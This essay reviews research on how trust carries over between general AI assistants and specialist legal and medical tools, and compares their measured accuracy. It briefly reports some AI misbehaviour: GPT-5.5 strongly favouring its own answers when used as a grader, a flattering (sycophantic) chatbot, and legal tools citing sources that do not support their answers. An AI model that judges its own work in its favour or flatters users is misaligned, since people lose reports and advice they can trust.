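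Their other explanation is more useful for thinking about narrow assistants. People may assume that whoever put a robot in a warehouse chose one that suits warehouse work, and so disregard what they saw it do elsewhere. A nurse could reason the same way about an assistant the hospital has installed. The nurse's experience with ChatGPT would then have little effect because the new setting would matter more, and the nurse's trust would depend on how carefully the hospital had chosen.

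### When one kind of answer fails

Users often get both good and bad answers in the same conversation. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied this with a betting game. A simulated system answered questions and gave a confidence figure with each answer. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and saw whether they had won. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

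In normal rounds, the system was right 70% of the time and gave higher confidence figures when it was right. For one group, the system gave wrong answers with confidence figures between 70% and 100% in five rounds near the start. This group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a group that had only normal rounds, and judged fewer answers correctly (78% compared with 89%). Its bets stayed lower through the 45 normal rounds that followed. Five correct answers with low confidence figures had a smaller negative effect.

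Another experiment mixed trivia and mathematics questions and included confident errors in only one type. Average bets fell by 0.94 cents on the type with errors and by 0.53 cents on the other, so the drop was a little over half as large on questions where the system had done nothing unusual.

The spread of distrust from one kind of question to the other was partly sensible, because both came with the same sort of confidence figure and the errors showed that a high figure could be worthless. A user has less reason to carry distrust over to a narrow tool that calculates its confidence in another way or shows none. The bets are only a rough measure of trust, because a participant who distrusted an answer could bet the full 10 cents that it was wrong.

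An experiment with a bank's chatbot seems to show the opposite. In *Effects of Prior Experience, Gender, and Age on Trust*, Law, van As and Følstad had 251 people ask a fictional bank's chatbot about loan rates, loan applications and an appointment. In some versions, the chatbot failed to understand the second request and never resolved it. Among women who used a humanlike version that failed this way, trust averaged 6.08 out of 7 for the first answer, 1.45 for the second and 5.22 for the third. Trust also fell and recovered in other groups, and the researchers describe trust in the chatbot as resilient.

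However, participants gave all these ratings after finishing the third task, when they were comparing three answers side by side. The ratings are evidence that people can tell a useless answer from a useful one, but they don't measure how far people trusted the chatbot when they began the third task. The failure also differed from the one in the betting game. When a chatbot asks the user to rephrase, the user can see that it is unable to help, whereas a confident wrong answer gives the user a reason to doubt the next confident answer.

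### From one system to another

In all these experiments, people stayed with one robot or one assistant. A narrow tool usually has its own name and often its own maker, so trust has to carry over from one product to another.

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, studied how one algorithm's failure affects what people expect from another. In one study, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to miscalculate such benefits in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Similar studies with a nationally representative sample and with technology workers also found differences of about half a point.

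Everyone in these three studies read about a failure, so people may already have expected more errors from algorithms. A fourth study, with 502 people, partly addressed this by telling everyone that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations are wrong. The difference remained, at 5.44 for the algorithm and 4.77 for the person.

Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as more alike than human officials. Participants rated them that way, and this perception statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point difference. Participants' knowledge of AI, measured with a 16-question test, made no difference. In a further study, the effect disappeared when the researchers told participants that the algorithms had little in common. This is stronger evidence than the ratings because the researchers controlled what participants heard.

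Longoni and colleagues regard this generalising as unfounded, because different agencies buy or build their own systems. But two assistants built on the same base model do share some faults, so generalising between them has more basis. The study also suggests that a developer can escape distrust simply by saying that its product is unlike the others, which may work whether or not the claim is true.

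Biswas and colleagues describe two other experiments of this kind. In *One Bad Apple* (2024), Richardson, Sachin and Schecter had people use several algorithms for prediction tasks. When one performed badly, people became less willing to use the other, unrelated algorithms. The researchers linked this to a loss of confidence in what people and AI can achieve together. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) found that people who saw one AI behave harmfully extended their distrust to AI systems in general, and did so more than with humans. But moral distrust may spread differently from doubts about accuracy, because it concerns what a system might do to people.

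Law and colleagues also asked participants in the bank study about their past experience with customer service chatbots. Those least satisfied with earlier chatbots gave the new one an average trust score of 3.28 out of 7, and the most satisfied gave it 5.41. How often people had used chatbots had no significant effect. The difference in scores may not show that trust carried over from earlier chatbots, because the researchers asked about past satisfaction only after people had used the new one. As they acknowledge, a good or bad experience with the bank's chatbot may have changed how people remembered earlier ones. People who generally like chatbots would also give high scores to both. To rule out these explanations, researchers would need to ask about past experience first, and preferably provide that experience themselves.

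### What people infer from a single answer

Carrying trust from one product to another starts with smaller inferences, from how a model answered one question to how it will answer the next. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 such inferences. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 standard test tasks in fields such as law, mathematics and logic.

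For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to the first did not change people's expectations for the second, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs where it would. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that did not, BERT correctly identified them 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. The subjects of the questions therefore matter a good deal. For example, a wrong answer in chemistry was likely to lower expectations for a question about metabolism, while a right answer about a television comedy did not change expectations for arithmetic.

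These inferences can be wrong even when they seem reasonable. Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly worked out a quantity in economics and then failed at simple arithmetic. It tracked players' positions correctly in one football puzzle but not in another that was almost identical. People who saw its first answer in each pair became more confident that it would get the second one right.

Vafa and colleagues then estimated the effect of such mistakes. They imagined users who rely on a model only when they think it likely enough to be right, and compared BERT's estimates of human beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. For users who required a 50% chance of a correct answer, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For users who required 99%, it scored lowest, at 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca scored 0.392. The researchers conclude that a stronger model can give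 cautious users false confidence. However, the difference between GPT-4 and Alpaca at 99% is very small and depends on predicted beliefs, so it is more a reason for further tests than an established effect.

Outside the laboratory, Dreyfuss and Raux also tested their account of how people judge AI, using an AI that gave parenting advice. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), users judged the AI by how similar texts look to a human reader, and drew strong conclusions from such differences between equally uninformative answers. For example, a parent might forgive an unhelpful answer about the right subject but lose patience with an equally unhelpful one that seems to miss the question, and then trust the AI less.

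### Does distrust spread further than trust?

The experiments described so far include more examples of distrust spreading than of trust spreading, partly because several researchers looked only for distrust. Longoni and colleagues had people read about failures, and Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced misleading confidence figures. Neither experiment had a matching group in which one system, or one kind of question, did unexpectedly well, so they show that distrust spreads but not whether trust would have spread as far.

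Vafa and colleagues directly compared the effects of wrong and right answers. Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that people would change their belief after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. The survey responses used to train BERT showed the same pattern. These figures measure how often people change their beliefs, but not by how much.

Under the Beta-binomial rule, a user who is confident in a system changes their expectation more after an error than after a success, so the difference does not have to be a bias towards distrust either. If the user's expectation is correct, right answers are frequent enough for the two effects to cancel out over time.

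A fair test of whether bad experience affects later trust more than good experience would compare experiences that are equally surprising. If someone expects 60% accuracy, an assistant that gets 30% right and one that gets 90% right are equally far from what they expect. The Biswas data could be used to check whether the 30% task lowered the next starting belief more than the 90% task raised it. The published models fit a single straight line, which assumes that bad and good experience have equal effects.

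Task difficulty may matter more than whether the experience was good or bad. In Soh and colleagues' driving simulation, after people watched the car succeed at a task, their trust in easier tasks differed from their trust in the watched task by 1.25 points, compared with 2.43 points for harder tasks. After failures, trust seemed to carry over more to harder tasks, but this result was not statistically significant. Dreyfuss and Raux's finding about failures on easy tasks fits this pattern. People also infer too much from successes at things humans find hard.

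On this evidence, a general assistant that makes an obvious mistake in simple arithmetic could put users off a legal tool built on the same model, even if the tool never calculates anything. An assistant that solves a very hard mathematical problem could make them trust the tool too much. Which effect is larger will depend on what each user has seen, and none of these experiments shows that distrust always spreads further than trust.

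### Two tools on one base model

No experiment in this section varied the accuracy of two tools that people had been told shared a base model. In the Biswas experiment and the betting game, people dealt with a single system, so there was no second product to connect with it. Longoni and colleagues asked about separate algorithms without saying that these had anything in common beyond their purpose. These studies show that experience can affect expectations for another task or system, but not how much a known link between two products adds to that effect.

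An experiment could give people a general assistant and then a narrow tool, each right 60% or 90% of the time. One group would learn that both run on the same model, and another that they run on different models. If people use that information, the assistant's accuracy should affect their initial belief about the tool more in the group that knows of the shared model. Varying the tool's accuracy would show how quickly people correct a wrong initial belief, and whether they accept more of the tool's wrong answers until they do.

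Such an experiment would need about 2,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a difference between the groups if the better first assistant raised starting beliefs by 5 points in the group that knew of the shared model and had no effect in the other. This assumes that beliefs had a standard deviation of 20 points. For comparison, Longoni and colleagues recruited 3,724 people across their 13 studies.

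## Experiments that change only the specialist label

The experiments on carry-over varied what people had seen a system do, but a specialist label can affect trust before people have seen the system do anything. To measure the label's effect, researchers show everyone the same content and randomly assign the description of its source. For example, half the participants might read diet advice attributed to "a chatbot" and half the same advice attributed to "a nutrition AI". Any difference between the two groups' ratings is then due to either the description or chance.

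Tools in everyday use differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a specialist label, but experimenters can also unintentionally change more than the label. If one description names a famous product and the other an unknown one, people may be responding to the fame rather than to the label.

### Television sets, wine shops and a robot

In the early 1990s, Stanford communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass tested specialist labels on television sets. According to a Stanford University News Service release, they told people that one of two identical sets was normally used for news and the other for entertainment. People found news "newsier" on the news set and entertainment more "entertaining" on the entertainment set.

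*The Media Equation*, Dourish's review of the 1996 book of that name by Reeves and Nass, describes an experiment comparing specialist televisions with a generalist one. Some people watched everything on a set labeled "news and entertainment television". Others watched the same news on a set labeled "news television" and the same entertainment on one labeled "entertainment television". Those with the specialist sets rated the news as more informative and objective, and the entertainment as more relaxing and enjoyable.

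Reeves and Nass concluded that people judge machines as they judge each other, by the rule that a jack of all trades is master of none. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, a talk on these experiments, Nass (1992) warned designers of "the dangers of general-purpose software".

Dourish thought the result might reveal more about American television than about machines. Reeves and Nass had already wondered whether viewers assumed the segments came from specialist networks, and a second experiment supported this. They still thought viewers were applying a social rule, but to networks rather than television sets. Dourish replied that viewers may simply know something about how networks finance and schedule their news.

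This disagreement matters for narrow assistants because any chatbot can gain trust by adopting a specialist label if people respond to the label by reflex. If they instead respond because they believe specialists make a better product, the label should work only where they hold that belief.

Koh and Sundar (2010), in *Effects of specialization in computers, web sites, and web agents*, asked 124 people to buy wine from a specially built website. They separately varied whether the recommending agent, the website and the computer were specialists or generalists. All three affected trust and decision time, and the effects depended on one another. Users of a narrow assistant may see similar layers, such as a general model inside a legal product on a law firm's website. The study is weak evidence of how the layers combine, though, because each of the eight combinations had only about 15 people.

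*Are specialist robots better than generalist robots?* (Sah, Yoo and Sundar, 2011) describes an experiment in which 38 people took a six-minute exercise lesson from a humanoid robot. Presenting the robot as a specialist or a generalist changed participants' affective (emotional) trust.

### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) report a July 2025 experiment in which 1,502 US adults read three conversations where a fictional person asked for health advice. About a third of the participants read that the advice came from a licensed nurse on an online patient portal, another third that it came from an "AI nurse" custom-trained on medical data, and the rest that it came from ChatGPT. ChatGPT was described as a general tool that can discuss health but is not purpose-built for clinical use.

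The table gives the average ratings. The first two columns cover a question about eating eggs when you have high cholesterol and one about going to the emergency room for chest discomfort. Participants rated the source's competence after all three conversations.

| Source of the advice | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Should the person follow it? (1 to 4) | Competence of the source (1 to 7) |
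|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 | 5.60 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 | 4.82 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 | 4.88 |

The human nurse scored higher than both AI sources on every measure. The AI nurse scored slightly below ChatGPT on every measure, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Given the published standard errors, the true difference in credibility probably lies between about 0.2 points in ChatGPT's favor and about 0.06 points in the AI nurse's favor. Inattention can't explain the lack of a significant difference, because the researchers removed anyone who could not correctly identify the source.

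A human credential, by contrast, did make a difference, as it had in earlier work. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice labeled as human-written 0.28 standard deviations more reliable than advice labeled as AI-written. They rated advice labeled "human + AI" no more reliable than advice labeled as coming from AI alone.

Landrum and colleagues also varied the advice itself. Some participants read the advice most people would expect, such as cutting down on saturated fat or going to the emergency room. Others read accurate advice that sounded wrong, such as eating full-fat dairy but fewer carbohydrates, or treating acid reflux because the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The surprising advice scored 0.20 points lower on credibility in the cholesterol case and 0.48 lower in the chest case. Some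 of the extra caution in the chest case may be sensible, since wrongly dismissing a heart attack does far more harm than an unnecessary trip to hospital.

Landrum and colleagues conclude that the content of advice matters more than its source. Content did have the larger effect on judgments of whether the person should follow the advice, but the two effects on credibility were about the same size. For narrow assistants, the more important result is that no source, including the human nurse and sources with a specialist label, significantly reduced the penalty for surprising advice. This matters because a specialist tool is most useful when it is right and the user's intuition is wrong.

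The third conversation, about freezing eggs to preserve fertility, came in neutral, conservative-leaning and liberal-leaning versions. Participants did not see the AI sources as less politically biased than the nurse, although the researchers had expected them to. They found the conservative version less credible than the other two, whichever source it was attributed to.

### Who responds to the label

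A specialist label can raise ratings from some people and lower them from others, leaving an average effect of zero. Landrum and colleagues measured medical scepticism by asking participants, for instance, whether they understood their own health better than most doctors. More sceptical people tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but scepticism was not significantly related to ratings of ChatGPT.

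Based on the published coefficients, someone one standard deviation above average in scepticism would rate the AI nurse about 0.17 standard deviations more competent than ChatGPT, while someone one standard deviation below average would rate it about 0.25 lower. The researchers suggest that the AI nurse appeals to sceptics because it offers medical expertise without a medical institution behind it. If so, a hospital that puts its own name on an "AI nurse" could lose that appeal. But this analysis was exploratory and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

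### Three explanations for the missing effect

Landrum and colleagues had expected the specialist description to help, and they offer three reasons why it may not have. Each participant saw only one source, so nobody compared the AI nurse with ChatGPT directly. ChatGPT may also benefit from its reputation and familiarity, while the AI nurse was new to everyone. Finally, people may already think that general assistants are competent in most fields, including health, so a reminder that ChatGPT wasn't built for clinics would do little to reduce trust in it unless the reminder also mentioned possible errors.

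The experiment is a limited test of the role of familiarity. If using chatbots had built ChatGPT's reputation, experienced users should have favoured it over the AI nurse more than other people did. The difference was in that direction, but it was small and not statistically significant. Experienced users gave higher ratings to every source, including the human nurse. This does not rule out familiarity as an explanation, because people can know ChatGPT's reputation without using it.

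Kelly and colleagues found that people expect an AI's ability to vary less between topics than a person's, which fits the belief that general assistants are competent at everything. Someone who thinks of AI that way has little reason to assume that ChatGPT, as a generalist, is worse than a specialist at a given task.

A "powered by" line, which names the base model under a specialist product, could help separate these explanations. Some participants would read advice from an "AI nurse" and others from an "AI nurse, powered by ChatGPT". If unfamiliarity lowered the AI nurse's ratings, the famous name should raise them. If people already assume that any modern AI is competent in health, the name should make little difference. If the problem was that participants had nothing to compare the AI nurse with, it should get higher ratings than the other source when the same people rate both. Landrum's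 experiment had no "powered by" condition, and neither did the two experiments in which a medical label helped.

### Where a medical label did help

Jiang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *More AI, Less Care-Seeking?*, ran an online experiment with 2,790 people in China in June and July 2025. Participants imagined seeing a family doctor with 15 years' experience about a persistent headache. Depending on the version, the doctor used no AI, a general model (with ChatGPT 4 and DeepSeek V3 as examples) or a medical model. When the doctor used AI, the AI's role ranged from background help to providing a plan that the doctor followed completely. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to stay with the doctor, and the average without AI was 5.94.

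| The AI's part in the visit | General AI | Medical AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background help; the doctor decides | 5.24 | 5.58 | 0.34 |
| Suggestions; the doctor checks them | 5.19 | 5.38 | 0.19 |
| A plan that the doctor follows | 4.16 | 4.66 | 0.50 |

Jiang and colleagues report the medical AI's average advantage as 0.152 points in their text, which is not significant, and as 0.349 in their results table, which is highly significant. The group averages fit the larger figure. That figure is about 0.22 standard deviations, and Landrum's competence ratings are precise enough to rule out an advantage of that size for the AI nurse over ChatGPT. The two experiments took place within a month of each other, so a change in public opinion is unlikely to explain the difference between their results.

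A likelier explanation is that the Chinese descriptions changed more than the label. With background help, the general AI organised the patient's records, while the medical AI highlighted abnormal results. At the next level, only the medical AI based its suggestions on guidelines, and at the highest, only the medical AI had a link to authoritative databases. A patient could reasonably prefer a tool with these features, whatever it was called.

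The question also concerned the doctor, and a patient may think less of a doctor who consults a general chatbot than of one who uses professional equipment, even with no view on which gives better answers. The AI's role in the visit mattered more than its type. People were less willing to stay with a doctor who followed a medical AI's plan (4.66) than with one who let a general AI sort the records (5.24).

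If people took "medical" as a sign of accuracy, the label should matter most when the AI makes the decision, because its errors then do the most harm. The label's advantage was largest in that case, but it was smallest at the middle level of AI involvement, and the researchers found no significant trend. So the data can't show whether people expected fewer errors from the medical AI or just had a better impression of the whole visit.

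Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*, also found a benefit from a professional label. Their 491 participants read about an AI for health questions, described as either general-purpose or professional. The professional label improved their attitude to using the AI, raised their intention to use it and lowered the risk they saw in it. Participants also read media messages that stressed either the benefits or the risks of such AI, and a report that earlier users had found it better or worse than expected. Favourable reports improved all three ratings too. The effect of each cue depended partly on the others, most clearly for perceived risk, but these interactions were small.

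Nobody in Liu and Zhang's experiment used the AI or saw an answer from it. That may be why the specialist label helped there but not in Landrum's experiment, where people could judge the advice for themselves. A label should matter most when people have little other information, as when they choose an app from a list. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but a single experiment could test it by showing the advice to only half of its participants.

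### Unnoticed labels and unused ones

Outside an experiment, people may not notice a label among everything else on the screen. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, had 774 people in Germany read short nutrition texts written by ChatGPT. For about half of them, a sentence below the text named ChatGPT as the author. The others saw no source. The sentence changed none of the ratings, including trustworthiness and intention to follow the advice. But only 41.5% of those shown the sentence noticed it, and those who did tended to have more education and to know more about nutrition.

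This suggests that the results of experiments like Landrum's, which keep only people who can identify the source, apply to unusually attentive readers. The name ChatGPT may still affect people who notice it.

Noticing a label does not guarantee an effect either. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people chatted with a bot that argued for a policy, and 97.8% of those who saw a label identifying it as AI remembered the label afterwards. Their support for the policy rose by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 12.6 points among people without the label. Under the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, these participants noticed the cue but seem to have given it little weight, whereas most of König's readers missed it.

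Both experiments compared an AI label with no label, so they are only indirect evidence about specialist labels. They still give reason for caution about small print such as "powered by", which many users may never read.

### The name and the writing

When people trust a general assistant, they may be responding to its name, the way it writes or both. An experiment with 199 US residents in January 2024 isolated the effect of the writing by hiding the source. Participants answered three obscure trivia questions with help from an unnamed AI assistant, gaining or losing 5 cents for each answer. Some saw text generated by ChatGPT, and others saw snippets that Google's search engine had taken from websites.

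The type of text did not significantly affect how often people followed the advice, and it had little effect on how much they trusted the assistant. After the first question, average trust was 5.04 out of 7 for ChatGPT's text and 4.99 for the snippets. Learning that the second answer was wrong had a larger effect on trust. At the third question, trust averaged 4.20 among people whose second answer had been wrong and 4.66 among those whose second answer had been right.

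So the wording of an early ChatGPT model did not by itself inflate trust. The test was narrow, with only three questions, and 23% of participants admitted looking for answers elsewhere. No participant saw the name, so the test could not measure its effect.

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* reports two experiments, with 1,222 people in total, that presented the same information as a typed ChatGPT reply, a spoken reply from a voice assistant or a static encyclopedia page. People found the information more credible in the conversational formats. In the first experiment, the sources were named ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia, so the name and the format changed together. A narrow assistant that keeps the chat format may therefore keep some of a general assistant's credibility even under a new name.

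### Ratings without wrong answers

In the experiment with ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia, the information on half of the topics contained factual errors or contradicted itself. The researchers could therefore compare how people rated good and bad information from each source, which most label experiments can't do. All of the advice in Landrum's experiment was accurate, and Liu and Zhang showed no advice at all. Without wrong answers, an experiment can show that a label raises trust, but not whether it brings trust closer to the tool's actual reliability or further from it.

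Suppose a specialist label leads users to accept 80 of every 100 answers instead of 70, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. If the tool is right 95% of the time, the ten extra answers they accept include, on average, 0.5 wrong ones. If it is right 60% of the time, they include four. The same increase in acceptance is therefore nearly harmless with the more accurate tool but much more harmful with the other. The harm would be greater still if the word "clinical" led users to stop checking, because the extra answers they accepted would then be mainly wrong ones they used to catch.

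Most of these experiments also measure opinions instead of behaviour. Landrum's participants judged whether a fictional person should follow some advice, and faced no consequences if they were wrong. Opinions can change without behaviour changing much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that warnings about a flattering chatbot lowered people's opinion of it but had limited effect on how far its advice swayed them.

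A written scenario also measures only initial trust. Under the Beta-binomial rule, suppose a label raises a user's starting belief from 80% to 85%, and the user gives that belief the weight of 20 past cases. After the user checks 10 answers, the label still adds 3.3 points to their belief, and after 50 it adds 1.4. If the user never learns which answers were right, the label keeps adding the full 5 points.

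To measure how the label affects calibration, researchers could give people a working assistant, randomly call it general or specialist, and separately set its accuracy at 60% or 90%. They could then use Schemmer's two ratios to test whether the label made people accept more right answers, more wrong ones or both. If people treat the label as a substitute for checking, those with the 60% tool should accept its wrong answers more often when it is called a specialist.

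## How accurate narrow tools are beside general models

Whether people overtrust narrow assistants depends on how often real ones are right. Most tests comparing narrow tools with general models come from law and medicine. The narrow tool did better in some and the general model in others, partly because researchers chose questions and counted errors in different ways.

### Legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 and three legal research tools on 202 legal questions. The tools were Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. All three retrieve legal documents before they answer, and the Westlaw tool appears to run on GPT-4. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly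 zero".

Eighty of the questions were about general legal research, and 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't choose questions because the tools failed on them.

They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support it. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined to answer, or answered correctly without citing anything. Only a correct answer with valid sources counted as accurate. The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers.

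| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. But the two Thomson Reuters tools also answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and the answers they gave were not significantly more trustworthy. Much of their advantage therefore came from leaving questions unanswered. The comparison also put GPT-4 at a disadvantage, because it had no access to documents and was instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

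LexisNexis later said that it promised "not perfection", only that all linked citations were free of hallucinations. By that standard, a citation is sound if its link leads to a real document, even if the document doesn't support the answer. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case that another judge had decided. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after the researchers published their first results.

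The products have changed since these percentages were measured. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test, and the GPT-4 model dates from April 2024. But a lawyer who believed the advertising at the time would have expected almost no false answers, although even the best tool gave about one false answer for every four accurate ones.

By late 2025 a general assistant could perform about as well as some specialist legal tools. In the legal research part of Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a benchmark report, ChatGPT and three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) answered 200 questions about US law. Half of the score was for accuracy, and the rest was for the quality of the sources and the suitability of the answer. All four products beat a group of practising lawyers and scored within four points of one another, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark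 Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). With 200 questions, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

The result doesn't cover the market-leading legal tools, which were missing from the test, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out. A February 2025 Vals report did test Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, but on other tasks, such as summarising documents. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that at least one major vendor took part in the research test and then kept its results private. A vendor is more likely to do that after a poor score, so the published scores may make legal tools as a group look better than they are. Even so, the three legal tools with published scores had no clear lead over ChatGPT.

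### Reference tools for doctors

Doctors can choose between general assistants and clinical tools such as OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers from the medical literature, or the AI in UpToDate, an established clinical reference work. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, reports that the company behind OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of physicians use it.

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared both clinical tools with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that the general models performed better. In the published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer of the first version saw "fundamental flaws" in the study's design and conclusions, but accepted that its basic observation, that general models score highly on standard benchmarks, might be right.

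Half a year later, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 answered 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. 149 US physicians, each working in their own specialty, compared the answers in pairs without knowing which system had written them.

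OpenEvidence came first on accuracy, usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. Feng and colleagues score each system by its win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy was 24.7 points, compared with about −2 for both Claude and Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. On a second set of questions, from OpenAI's HealthBench, OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, but its win difference fell to 14.1 points.

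There are reasons to discount the result somewhat. OpenEvidence ran the survey, although the researchers are independent of the company and agreed on the method beforehand. Of the 12,000 physicians invited, 1.2% finished. The main questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, who may bring it the kinds of questions it handles well. Its lead was smaller among physicians without an OpenEvidence account. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons, and the physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

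Length had the opposite effect in the legal test, because one false statement was enough to fail an answer and each extra sentence added another chance of one. The Westlaw tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. A wordy tool could therefore do badly when errors are counted, even if it does well when people choose the answer they prefer.

Feng and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results conflict with the study that favoured general models. That study took its questions from an organisation's ChatGPT system instead of OpenEvidence, and doctors may use the two for different purposes. Its 12 graders came from one institution, scored each answer on its own against a fixed list of criteria and, as far as Feng and colleagues know, were not matched to questions by specialty. If the choice of questions explains the conflict, both results may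 be right, and each type of tool may be better at answering its own users' questions.

When physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 on accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 14.7% of the time, and otherwise rated them about equal. That is a reason for a doctor to choose OpenEvidence, but the doctor can't judge from it how often to believe the tool's answers. A physician can prefer the more precise of two correct answers, so the same result could occur if both tools were nearly always right or if both were often wrong.

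Researchers also can't safely replace the physicians with AI graders to get more data. Feng and colleagues had the three general models judge the same pairs. Their judgments mostly matched the physicians' on which system was best but not on the rest of the ranking, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers.

### ChatGPT Health and the emergency room

ChatGPT Health allows the closest thing to a direct comparison between a narrow tool and related general models, because OpenAI makes both. It launched in January 2026 as a health feature for the public. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days of launch in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. At the time, it ran on gpt-5-mini, one of the smaller GPT-5 models.

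The researchers tested ChatGPT Health on triage, which means deciding how soon a patient needs care. Three physicians wrote or reviewed 30 cases. Each case had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood tests. ChatGPT Health had to choose whether the patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. The researchers ran each of the 60 versions 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether the patient mentioned a misleading remark from a friend or relative.

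In the cases with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health was right for 93.0% of patients who needed a doctor within weeks and 76.9% of those who needed one within two days. It was right for only 35.2% of those who could stay at home, and told most of the rest to see a doctor. Of the 64 patients who needed the emergency department, it was right for 31 (48.4%) and told the other 33 to be seen within 24 to 48 hours.

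ChatGPT Health did well on ordinary complaints, so someone who learned to trust it on those would trust it far too much in an emergency of the kind tested. Its warnings were also inconsistent. When a patient reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 runs without test results, but in none of the 16 runs that included normal test results.

The headline 52% failure rate on emergencies comes from just four of the 60 versions, which covered an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes), each with and without findings. ChatGPT Health underrated the asthma attack in 28 of 32 runs and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32, so neither condition's failure rate was close to the average. In an extra set of textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, it didn't underrate any in 128 runs.

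Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the test resembled an exam. The prompt required the system to answer with one of four letters, use only the information given and ask no clarifying questions. They ran the same 60 versions, without the variations in race, reassurance and other factors, through six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also rewrote each case as a patient might describe it and let the models answer in prose. AI judges then assigned each answer to one of the four levels.

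| System, wording and form of answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 | Emergencies underrated, 4 cases |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, original wording, letter | 80.0% | 25% (1 of 4) |
| General models, original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| General models, original wording, prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| General models, patient's wording, prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| General models, patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

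On the matched cases, the health product did about as well as general models. The comparison can't isolate what OpenAI's health features added, because the six models differ from gpt-5-mini. Measuring that would require running plain gpt-5-mini on the same prompts.

The failure rate on the four emergencies ranged from 17% to 50% depending on the format. All the prose answers counted as failures recommended care the same day or within two days, and many added conditional advice, such as going to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high. The judges had to reduce such a plan to one letter. Making models choose a letter themselves did not always help, though. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely.

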